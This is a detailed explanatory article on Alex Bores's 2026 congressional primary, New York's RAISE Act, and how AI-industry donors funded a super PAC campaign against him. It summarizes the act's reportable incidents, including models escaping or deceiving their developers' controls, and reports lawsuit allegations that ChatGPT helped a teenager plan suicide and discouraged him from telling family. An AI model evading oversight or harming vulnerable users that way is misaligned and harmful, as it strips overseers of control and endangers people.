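# The argument over AI billionaire and Trump donor money in Alex Bores's 2026 campaign for Congress

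## The candidate, the law he wrote and the super PAC that opposed him

Alex Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who ran in 2026 for an open seat in Congress. In 2025 he had guided one of the first American laws on the safety of the most powerful AI systems through the state legislature. That summer a group of AI executives and investors set up a political spending network called Leading the Future, and in November its leaders named Bores as the first candidate they would try to defeat. He and his allies responded by attacking the network's donors, above all Greg Brockman, the co-founder and president of OpenAI, who with his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future and another $25 million to Donald Trump's super PAC. Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblymember, beat Bores in the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.

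### The candidate and the seat

Bores grew up on Manhattan's Upper East Side, studied industrial relations and economics at Cornell, and later earned a master's degree in computer science at Georgia Tech. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, where his jobs included leading work for federal agencies. He says he left because he disagreed with the company's decision to renew its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bloomberg later published conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputed, and his opponents used his Palantir job against him. He then held two jobs at smaller technology companies before winning his Assembly seat in November 2022. In *Alex Bores* (2026), an essay he wrote for The Nation a week before the primary, he describes himself as the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win office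 at any level in New York State.

Bores ran in New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12), which includes the Upper West Side, the Upper East Side and Midtown. Jerrold Nadler, who had served in the House since 1992, announced on 2 September 2025 that he would not run again. Nadler had won 80.6% of the vote in 2024, so the Democratic nominee was all but certain to win the seat. Only registered Democrats could vote in the party's primary. Open, safe seats in Manhattan are rare, and a large field formed at once. Bores joined it in October.

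By the spring four candidates stood out. Lasher represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly and had the support of Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, had a large following on social media. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican activist, ran on a promise to impeach Trump. Bores had written the AI law. They differed little on policy. Bores could not name a disagreement with Lasher when a writer for The New Yorker asked him to. That similarity probably helps explain why so much of the campaign was about who was paying for whose advertisements.

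### The RAISE Act

Bores wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, with the state senator Andrew Gounardes. Its main duties fall on a few very large companies. Under the final text, which the New York State Senate publishes as bill S. 8828, a "large frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must do the following:

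- Publish a safety framework. This is a document describing how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to lower the risk, and how it guards unreleased models against theft.
- Publish a report on each new model, no later than its release, with a summary of the risk assessments and of any part that outside evaluators played in them.
- Report a critical safety incident to a state office within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

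The law defines "catastrophe" narrowly. It must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, and it must involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law doesn't require models to pass a safety test before release. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can penalize companies that don't follow theirs.

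The legislature passed an earlier version in June 2025. Hochul signed it on 19 December only after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company had to comply with it during the campaign.

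The June version of the RAISE Act covered companies based on how much they spent on computing. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the amendments replaced that test with one based on $500 million in revenue, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Caitlin Andrews, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the result as a dialing back that followed pressure from the technology industry. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, lawyers at the firm Morrison Foerster judge that the core transparency requirements remain largely intact and that the main change is a narrower definition of who must meet the heaviest ones. These accounts are compatible, since the duty to publish and report survived but applies to fewer companies and carries smaller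 fines. In June 2026 Bores was still calling the law the strongest AI safety law in the country, but its lead over California's cannot be large, because Hochul's amendments had modeled it on a California statute.

### What a super PAC may do, and what it must disclose

An individual may give a candidate for the House no more than $3,500 per election. A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, and spend them on elections. But it may not give to a federal candidate directly, in kind or through coordinated communications, according to *Registering as a Super PAC* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency to which committees report. It can instead make independent expenditures, which the FEC's *Other filers* defines as communications that expressly urge the election or defeat of an identified candidate and are not coordinated with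 any candidate. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling allowed companies and unions to spend without limit on elections and a lower court's *SpeechNow* ruling extended that reasoning to committees that only spend independently.

A super PAC must register with the FEC and report everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. Without this rule, there would have been no argument about Leading the Future's donors, because the public would not have known who they were. But the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the reports may not show the original source of the money, because the listed donor may be a company or another committee.

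Leading the Future is a group of super PACs with a nonprofit attached. The main super PAC, also called Leading the Future, collects most of the money and passes some of it on to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, found that the main committee gave each of them $5 million in the last months of 2025. Think Big reported $5.5 million in receipts for that period, made up of the transfer and $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway. A voter who looked up the group behind an advertisement against Bores would therefore have seen that most of its money came from the parent committee, and would have had to open the parent's report, which names its donors, to see who was behind the transfer.

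The nonprofit, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for advocacy groups, and does not have to publish its donors. NOTUS reported that it also received $5 million from the main super PAC in late 2025, a gift that is public only because the super PAC had to list it. Groups of this kind can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and criticize his record on AI, provided they avoid phrases such as "vote against" or "defeat". Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI's job was to advertise for federal rather than state regulation while the super PACs worked on elections. By the end of August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot trace a sizable part of the money in the network, which announced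 in April that it had raised more than $140 million since its launch, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

### Leading the Future and its first target

The network went public on 25 August 2025, backed by $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists the first backers as Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Conway, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. Its leaders came from both parties. Josh Vlasto had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. Zac Moffatt had run digital operations for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and was chief executive of Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with Republican clients. They planned to support candidates from both parties, starting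 in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

Their stated aim was a single national framework for AI in place of a "patchwork" of state laws. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House put into the 2025 budget bill and the Senate removed after members of both parties objected. A second attempt in Congress failed later that year. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order is weaker than a statute, which only Congress can pass, so people who objected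 to state AI laws had reason to spend on congressional races.

Leading the Future's leaders have mostly described the benefits of the national framework rather than its contents. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Vlasto promises one that "creates jobs for American workers, wins the race against China" and protects children, users and communities. His joint statement with Moffatt the previous November is much the same. Neither passage names a duty that the framework would place on an AI developer, and critics could conclude that it would impose none. Supporters could fairly reply that a company operating in fifty states has an ordinary interest in one set of rules. But the RAISE Act is an awkward example of a patchwork of state laws, at least in its final form, because Hochul's amendments brought it into line with California's law.

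The founders modeled their approach on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors and Vlasto was its spokesman. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. The crypto industry's super PACs spent more than $130 million on that year's general elections, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, and also supported winning Democrats such as Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who went on to vote for major cryptocurrency legislation. It is hard to say how many of those results the money caused. Brown, for example, was running in a state that Trump won by eleven points. But Fairshake's reputation may have mattered more than its actual effect, because a legislator who believes Brown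 lost his seat for opposing an industry has a reason to keep quiet, even if that belief is wrong.

Bores was an obvious first target for that approach. Nancy Scola (2026) notes in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* that many people considered his bill, as the legislature passed it, the most far-reaching in the country. She describes the tactic as hurting him so badly that other politicians would back away from regulating AI at all. Bores says the founders stated publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him. One new member out of 435 could neither pass nor block a national framework, so spending millions to keep him out makes most sense as a warning to others.

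Moffatt and Vlasto named Bores as a target on 17 November 2025. In a statement that CNBC reported and Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025) reposted, they accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" and said the RAISE Act would "open the door for China". Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the act, so the announcement may have been aimed at officials in Albany as well as voters in Manhattan, though no public evidence shows that it influenced her. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, congratulated Bores the same day and treated the attack as proof of his standing on AI safety.

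The leaders first promised to spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later, by Bores's account, they raised the pledge to at least $10 million. In June he wrote that Leading the Future "is spending $10 million" to stop him, but that was the amount pledged. The network spent about $8 million on the race, according to Fortune.

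## How the donors' money reached the advertisements

Greg and Anna Brockman made both of their $25 million gifts in September 2025. MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, had no part in the New York race. Leading the Future's money reached the race through Think Big, which paid for the advertisements against Bores. FEC filings show most of this route. But the figures in the press are hard to compare, because some are amounts donors had promised, some are totals a whole network said it had raised, and some are amounts a single committee received.

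### The gift to Trump's super PAC

MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). The largest gift in that period was $25 million, about a quarter of the total. Bloomberg Government credits it to Greg Brockman alone, while the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) credits it to Brockman and his wife. Foris DAX, which operates the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, gave $20 million.

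Over a longer period, the Brockmans tie for second place among donors to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, counted $305 million in gifts to the group after the 2024 election. Foris DAX gave the most, $30 million. The Brockmans gave $25 million, as did the pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren, combined. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, extends the count to the end of March 2026. By then Foris DAX had given $35 million, and Diane Hendricks, a billionaire Republican donor, had also given $25 million. A writer in January 2026 could therefore fairly call the Brockmans the super PAC's largest donors of the previous six months, but would have been wrong to call them its largest donors without specifying the period.

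The gift to MAGA Inc. did not pay for anything in NY-12. Think Big's only donors were Leading the Future and the investor Ron Conway, and Leading the Future's filings list no money from MAGA Inc. MAGA Inc. entered 2026 with more than $304 million in cash, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* (2026). In February the Brennan Center found that it had so far spent only $1.7 million, for the Republican who won a special election in Tennessee. The gift is relevant to the argument about Bores only as evidence about the donors.

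Brockman was new to giving on this scale. NOTUS found that his largest federal contribution before September 2025 was $2,700, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. His disclosed gifts since then make him a megadonor. As a co-founder of OpenAI, he may well be a billionaire too, but campaign filings can't confirm that because they record donations, not wealth. Claypool calls Hendricks and the investor Jeff Yass billionaires, but in the same sentence identifies Brockman only as OpenAI's president.

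### What Leading the Future received

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the period from its creation to 31 December 2025 lists $50.1 million in contributions. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million on 22 August, and Perplexity gave $100,000 the same day. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. Bank interest brought total receipts to $50.3 million.

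The filing lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, with a note to see the attribution below. It then lists $12.5 million each for the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, and labels both entries as a partnership attribution. All three entries describe the same $25 million, so the accounts that report $25 million from the firm and those that report $12.5 million from each founder are both correct.

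In a complaint to the FEC, the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm. Adding these entries to the gifts from the Brockmans and Perplexity gives $125.1 million, which overstates the actual total at that point, $75.1 million, by $50 million.

Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026, bringing Leading the Future's total to $75.1 million. The committee again attributed half of the gift to each of the firm's founders. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter of the year lists no other contribution, so the Brockmans' share of the committee's money fell from half at the end of 2025 to a third.

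At the start, Andreessen and Horowitz pledged $50 million to Leading the Future and the Brockmans pledged another $50 million, according to Massoglia (2025), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, a Brennan Center briefing. Andreessen and Horowitz had paid in full by February. The Brockmans still owed half when New Yorkers voted in June, and they now seem unlikely to pay it. Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, published on 1 October. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on a site that tracks political spending by technology companies, lists no gift from either Brockman to the network after September 2025. It was accurate to say during the primary that the Brockmans had pledged $50 million, but they had given only $25 million, which is still their total.

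Their combined donations to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. also happen to total $50 million, so readers could easily confuse the two figures.

The filings show that OpenAI president Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, but they list no donation from OpenAI itself. Claypool notes that the company has tried to distance itself from its executives' political activity, but also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped start Leading the Future.

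### Network totals and committee receipts

Leading the Future's leaders usually quote a total for the whole network, which is much larger than any figure in the filings. In January 2026 they said that the super PACs and nonprofit groups had together raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash, as NOTUS (2026) reported on the day the main committee filed. That filing accounted for $50.3 million of the amount raised. Conway's $500,000 and a $250,000 gift to American Mission bring the sum to about $51 million, so about $74 million doesn't appear in the super PACs' reports.

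Some of the money was presumably in Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, since the three super PACs held all but $20 million of the network's cash at the end of the year, or about $50 million. The $125 million reported in January probably also included promises. In April, Axios reported a total of more than $140 million, only around $15 million above the January figure, although the main super PAC alone had taken in $25 million in between. The totals make sense if the January figure already counted some or all of the money that Andreessen Horowitz had promised but did not pay until February. If it also counted the Brockmans' second $25 million, $50 million of the $125 million had not yet arrived, which would explain most of the gap between the money raised and the money in the bank. The network's leaders have not published a breakdown that would settle this.

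Citation Needed's tracker counts $5 million twice in its combined figure for the network's super PACs. It gives a total of $80.8 million, made up of $75.1 million for Leading the Future, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. But $5 million of Think Big's money had come from Leading the Future, so outside donors had given the three committees about $75.9 million.

These are the disclosed gifts by the main donors, including the gift to MAGA Inc., with the committee that received each one:

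| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient | Could it have paid for ads against Bores? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen Horowitz (half each to Andreessen and Horowitz) | $25 million | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future | Yes, through Think Big |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future | Yes, through Think Big |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future | Yes, through Think Big |
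| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future | Yes, through Think Big |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | September 2025 | MAGA Inc. | No |
| Ron Conway | $500,000 | 21 October 2025 | Think Big | Yes, directly |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | By 31 December 2025 | American Mission | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz (half each to Andreessen and Horowitz) | $25 million | 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future | Yes, through Think Big |

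The other donors had longer political records than the Brockmans. Massoglia reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $70 million to cryptocurrency super PACs such as Fairshake in the 2024 cycle and $7 million to Right for America, a pro-Trump group. Claypool cites a May 2026 New York Times count of $115.5 million in political spending by Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, less than half of which went to Leading the Future. Conway is a Democratic donor who supported Kamala Harris in 2024. Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder behind Lonsdale Enterprises, gave $1 million that year to America PAC, Elon Musk's pro-Trump group.

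### From Leading the Future to Think Big

Leading the Future's filings show mainly transfers to affiliates, along with payments to lawyers, consultants and a pollster. It doesn't buy advertisements, and the Campaign Legal Center found that the group had reported no independent expenditures by the end of April 2026.

Think Big registered with the FEC on 15 October 2025. Conway's $500,000 arrived six days later, before any money from Leading the Future, its parent committee. Leading the Future sent Think Big its first $5 million on 15 December and sent American Mission the same amount that day. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), part of the AI politics publication's campaign finance tracker, lists another $5 million for each on 24 February 2026. By 14 October Think Big had received $24.5 million from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and Conway was still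 its only other donor.

The parent super PAC, Leading the Future, at first reported only one donation to the nonprofit Build American AI, of $500,000 on 9 October 2025, although NOTUS's article on the January filings gives the impression that the nonprofit also received $5 million. The super PAC's next filing shows $3 million in the same category, but Axios identifies the recipient as American Mission Florida, a committee for state elections. Most of the money that Build American AI later held must therefore have come from other sources, such as donors whose names aren't public or transfers after March.

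None of Lonsdale's disclosed money went to the New York race. His company gave its $250,000 to American Mission, a national committee that spends only on Republicans. Think Big has reported no money from Lonsdale or American Mission, and Leading the Future has reported none from Lonsdale. *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), an Associated Press story that Fortune carried, names him among the major Trump donors funding the group that spent millions against Bores. He does fund the network, but the filings show that his money went to a different part of it. He could also have given to Build American AI, which would not have to report it, but there is no evidence either way.

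### What Think Big spent against Bores

Think Big started small, spending nearly $120,000 on a first advertisement and $326,000 on a second by January 2026, as City & State (2026) reported. Bores had meanwhile sent the group a letter demanding that it stop making what he called false statements about his work at Palantir.

Super PACs must report independent expenditures of $1,000 or more within 24 hours during the last 20 days before an election. Earlier in the race, they must report larger ones within 48 hours, so their spending is fairly easy to follow. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) of 14 February lists two digital advertising payments, for $113,611 and $11,111, and a running total of $1.22 million for the race since 1 January. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* (2026) put the total at $2.3 million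 by mid-March. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint of 5 May put the network's spending against Bores at "over $2.4 million", by which time the attack had almost stopped for six weeks.

The spending total then rose sharply, from $4.17 million on 4 June, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, to $6.47 million on 10 June, according to the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that Think Big filed that day.

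| Point in 2026 | Think Big's spending against Bores |
| --- | --- |
| January, first two advertisements | about $446,000 |
| 14 February | $1.22 million |
| Mid-March | $2.3 million |
| Start of May | just over $2.4 million |
| 4 June | $4.17 million |
| 10 June | $6.47 million |
| Mid-June | $7.6 million |
| Final total | $8.16 million |

Almost half of the money was spent in the last 19 days before the primary. The network had pledged at least $10 million, and for most of the campaign Bores was contending with that pledge more than with actual advertising. At the start of June, Think Big had spent less than half of the amount that he and his supporters had been quoting since December. It eventually spent about 82% of that amount.

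The $8.16 million may understate the full cost because it covers only what Think Big reported as independent expenditures against Bores. By late April the committee had also spent $1.7 million on operating costs, and the Campaign Legal Center's list of its payments includes research and polling. Some of that work probably concerned Bores, since he was the only candidate Think Big opposed. Build American AI could also have run issue advertisements about him without reporting them to the FEC. The network may therefore have spent closer to $10 million, although no public document proves it.

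Think Big spent far more on Bores's race than on any other. Transformer's tracker shows $18.79 million in independent expenditures by Think Big up to 1 December, 43% of it against Bores. The next largest sum was $1.43 million in support of Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in independent expenditures by the whole network in 50 races, 22% of it on Bores. He was the only candidate the network spent a significant amount to oppose.

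The last publicly visible recipient is Lantern Production Consultants LLC. By the end of April, Think Big had paid Lantern $6.5 million, or 96.8% of everything it had spent. The Campaign Legal Center found that Lantern was formed on 30 October 2025, two weeks after Think Big registered. It had no website and no other political client, and its address was a private mailbox shop in Sparks, Nevada. American Mission used a similar company, registered in Delaware on the same day as Lantern. Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, television, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting, a wide range for a new firm. Its reports don't name the companies that made the advertisements or booked the airtime.

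The Campaign Legal Center argues that this is illegal. A committee must name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. In a 1983 opinion about Walter Mondale's campaign, the FEC allowed a committee to list only its media firm and not the businesses the firm hired. The FEC relied on the firm being separate from the campaign, having negotiated its contract at arm's length and expecting to have other clients. The complaint contends that Lantern lacks this independence and exists to hide the real recipients.

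The super PACs deny wrongdoing, and the law is less settled than the complaint's main argument suggests. As the Campaign Legal Center acknowledges in a footnote, three FEC commissioners voted in 2022 to dismiss a similar case. They held that a committee must name the final recipient only if the first recipient is merely a conduit. Lantern could still count as a conduit if it did no work of its own, but a mailbox and a missing website don't prove that. The practice continued after the complaint, and by October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept.

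Lantern matters less to the argument about donors than it might seem. It hides who did the work, but the names of the donors who funded that work were public well before the primary.

### How much of it was the Brockmans' money

No filing ties a particular donor's dollar to a particular advertisement. Any figure for the Brockmans' share depends on a rule for dividing up the money, and the simplest rule is proportional. It treats each committee's account as a mixture, so that every dollar leaving the account contains the same blend of donors. The calculation then runs as follows:

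1. Think Big received $25.0 million by 14 October 2026, of which $24.5 million, or 98%, came from Leading the Future.
2. Leading the Future received $75.1 million in contributions, of which $25 million, or 33.3%, came from the Brockmans.
3. The Brockmans' share of Think Big's money was therefore 98% of 33.3%, or about 32.6%.
4. Applied to the $8.16 million that Think Big spent against Bores, that share comes to about **$2.7 million**.

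By the same method, Andreessen and Horowitz paid for about $5.3 million of the campaign against Bores, Conway for about $160,000 and Perplexity for about $11,000.

The calculation assumes that Leading the Future received no large gifts after March 2026, which fits the donor lists in the trackers. It leaves out bank interest, which was under 1% of receipts. It also ignores the order in which the money arrived, which affects the result most. When Leading the Future made its first transfer in December 2025, the Brockmans had supplied half of its contributions. If their share had stayed at half, they would have paid for about $4 million of the spending against Bores. But Andreessen Horowitz's second gift came in February, before most of the advertisements ran, so a day-by-day calculation would give a figure much closer to $2.7 million.

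Other rules give very different answers. If Think Big spent its money in the order it came in, Conway's $500,000 would have been enough to pay for both of the first two advertisements, and the Brockmans would have paid for neither. Another test is whether the campaign against Bores would have happened without the Brockmans' money. Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million was twice what Leading the Future sent to Think Big for all of its races, so the network could have run all the advertisements without the Brockmans. It would have had less to spend elsewhere, and perhaps less confidence in promising $10 million for a single primary.

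About $2.7 million is still a reasonable estimate of the Brockmans' share of the advertising against Bores, as long as people treat it as an accounting convention. It is nearly 800 times the $3,500 that one person could give directly to a candidate in the primary, but only about 11% of what the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future and about 5% of what they gave to the two super PACs together. Bores and his allies criticized Greg Brockman most, but by this estimate Andreessen and Horowitz paid for twice as much of the advertising against Bores as the Brockmans did.

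## The argument made by the Objection newsletter and other commentators

In May 2026 Eliza Orlins connected the donors' money to the death of a 16-year-old in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a post in her Substack newsletter, *Objection: Everything*. Orlins has worked as a public defender in Manhattan for 15 years. She also ran for Manhattan district attorney in 2021 and appeared on the television shows *Survivor* and *The Amazing Race*, according to *Objection*, Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter. The newsletter has hundreds of paying subscribers, so the post probably reached far fewer people than the New York Times podcast on which Ezra Klein criticized the same donors in April. But Orlins went further than most commentators in saying what she thought the donors wanted, and readers can check much of her reasoning against the text of the RAISE Act and the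 campaign filings.

### From a lawsuit to a motive

Orlins begins with Adam Raine, a Californian who started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot became his closest confidant, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress and helped him plan his death. Their complaint is the source of the number in Orlins's headline and of the allegation that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

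OpenAI denies responsibility. Loreben Tuquero (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported the company's claims that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court full transcripts under seal. Orlins reports what OpenAI said about the terms of use and the crisis resources, but leaves out the earlier risk factors and the objection that the chats were quoted selectively. Seven other parties sued the company in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that they say ChatGPT reinforced. All eight cases were still pending that December.

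The post then turns to Bores, who Orlins says "wrote the law to stop it". She writes that Greg Brockman gave to both Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. in the same calendar year. She concludes that the donors are spending this money because they are afraid of "accountability when their products kill people".

Put as premises and a conclusion, her argument runs roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT contributed to the deaths of Adam Raine and other users.
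2. The RAISE Act makes OpenAI tell the public about such cases.
3. Brockman, OpenAI's president, is paying for a campaign to defeat the man who wrote the act.
4. Brockman gave the same amount to Trump's super PAC in the same year.
5. Therefore the purpose of the money is to spare OpenAI from accountability for these deaths.

The courts have yet to rule on the first premise, but the argument does not depend on it. A company has reason to worry about lawsuits like these even if it expects to win, because they are expensive and attract lawmakers' attention.

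The third premise is mostly right. Leading the Future says it opposes Bores because of his legislation, which it told WIRED (2026) would "handcuff" the whole country's ability to lead on AI jobs and innovation. So the two sides agree that his work on AI law made him a target, but disagree about why the donors object to that work. Orlins is wrong, however, to describe the network's "stated mission" as defeating candidates who support AI regulation. Its launch statement, quoted in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, promised to "elect pro-innovation candidates at scale". Her description may still be a fair account of what the network does.

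### Whether the RAISE Act covers a death like Adam Raine's

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. Orlins calls the RAISE Act the law under which, when a chatbot helps a child plan his suicide, "the public gets to know about it". But companies have to report only a "critical safety incident". The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists four kinds:

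- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that it learns in training), and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophe in the act's sense takes place (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage).
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

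A single death is reportable if it results from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control. Nobody alleges that anyone tampered with ChatGPT's weights. The act doesn't define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that a developer has lost control of a chatbot that breaks the developer's rules on self-harm, but that would stretch the phrase a long way. Adam was talking to a product that OpenAI had released and was running as usual, and the act's other provisions on control concern things like cyberattacks and models that evade their developers. A single death like his is almost certainly not reportable.

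Even if it were, the public would not hear about it from the report, because companies report to a state office and the act exempts their reports from New York's freedom of information law. From 2028 the office will publish a yearly summary with anonymized, aggregated information. Orlins also expects the act to make companies publish what their "internal monitoring already knows", but the safety frameworks they must publish deal only with catastrophic risks. OpenAI could therefore comply without disclosing how often its systems flag messages about self-harm.

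The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would not have helped her much either. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set a higher threshold for "critical harm", at 100 people dead or seriously injured. It would have required companies to report a critical failure of their technical controls, which sounds closer to the failure the Raines allege, but only if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Unlike the final act, it did not require the deaths to come from a single incident, so a lawyer could perhaps have argued that many separate suicides added up to critical harm. The lawyer would also have had to show that the chatbot acted without meaningful human intervention and that its conduct would be a crime if a person had done it.

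The dates also count against the claim that Bores wrote the law to stop such deaths. The Senate printed its version of the bill in March 2025, while Adam was alive, and the legislature passed it in June, two months before his parents sued. The act doesn't give families a right to sue under it, and it leaves their rights under other laws unchanged. The eight cases against OpenAI would therefore proceed the same way whether or not Bores reached Congress.

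Others had read the act this way before Orlins. When Leading the Future named Bores as its target in November 2025, The Tech Oversight Project described the act as protection from harms that included chatbots "already claiming young people's lives". Andrew Gounardes, the act's Senate sponsor, encouraged the same impression when he compared AI without safeguards to letting a child ride in a car without a seatbelt. New York's provisions on companion chatbots are separate, in Article 47 of the *General Business Law*, while the RAISE Act is Article 44-B.

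Orlins could repair her premise by dropping the link to this particular law. She could reasonably suspect that OpenAI's president wants to keep Bores out of Congress because a legislator who has passed one AI law may well pass others, including laws on chatbots. But that motive is much more general, and Adam Raine's case would then illustrate what AI regulation might address, rather than what the donors are trying to hide.

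### What the two gifts show

Both gifts came from a couple. In a June 2026 statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI said that Leading the Future had received support from Brockman "and his wife Anna". Orlins is right that both gifts came in the same calendar year, and they also came in the same month.

The correction does little to weaken her argument, since married couples often share their finances. Her claim that Brockman is "now spending millions" against Bores is a more serious overstatement. By the start of May, Think Big had spent about $2.4 million on the race, and the Brockmans' proportional share was roughly $800,000.

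Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. is almost no help in explaining why he gave to a different committee, because two different motives make it about equally likely. He might well have given money to a president who opposes state AI laws to protect OpenAI from liability for harm to its users. He could also have done so because he sincerely believed that fifty sets of state rules would slow down a useful technology. The gift does show that he was willing to pay for the rest of Trump's program, or at least to put up with it, and many Democratic voters would care about that for its own sake.

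Other donors made only one of the two kinds of gift. Ron Conway, a Harris supporter, gave to Think Big, while the cryptocurrency company Foris DAX gave to MAGA Inc. but not to Leading the Future. A shared interest in AI policy explains Conway's gift better than any view about Trump does.

There is better evidence than the matching sums for a connection between the network and the White House. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that Leading the Future would align itself with the regulatory views of David Sacks, then Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser. If so, the Brockmans' two gifts could have served one policy. But that policy was a light national standard for AI, a much broader aim than escaping blame for suicides.

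The timing also counts against Orlins's account of the motive. Leading the Future went public on 25 August 2025 with the Brockmans' backing already promised, and the earliest press reports of the Raine lawsuit that Tuquero lists are from 26 August. OpenAI may have known about the complaint before then, and it could have feared lawsuits in general, but the founders had planned the network and raised its first money before this case became a public problem for the company.

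### Her forecast about the advertisements

Orlins told her readers that the advertising was just starting. She predicted that the ads would not mention Brockman or OpenAI and would use words like "extreme", "out of touch" and "wrong for New York".

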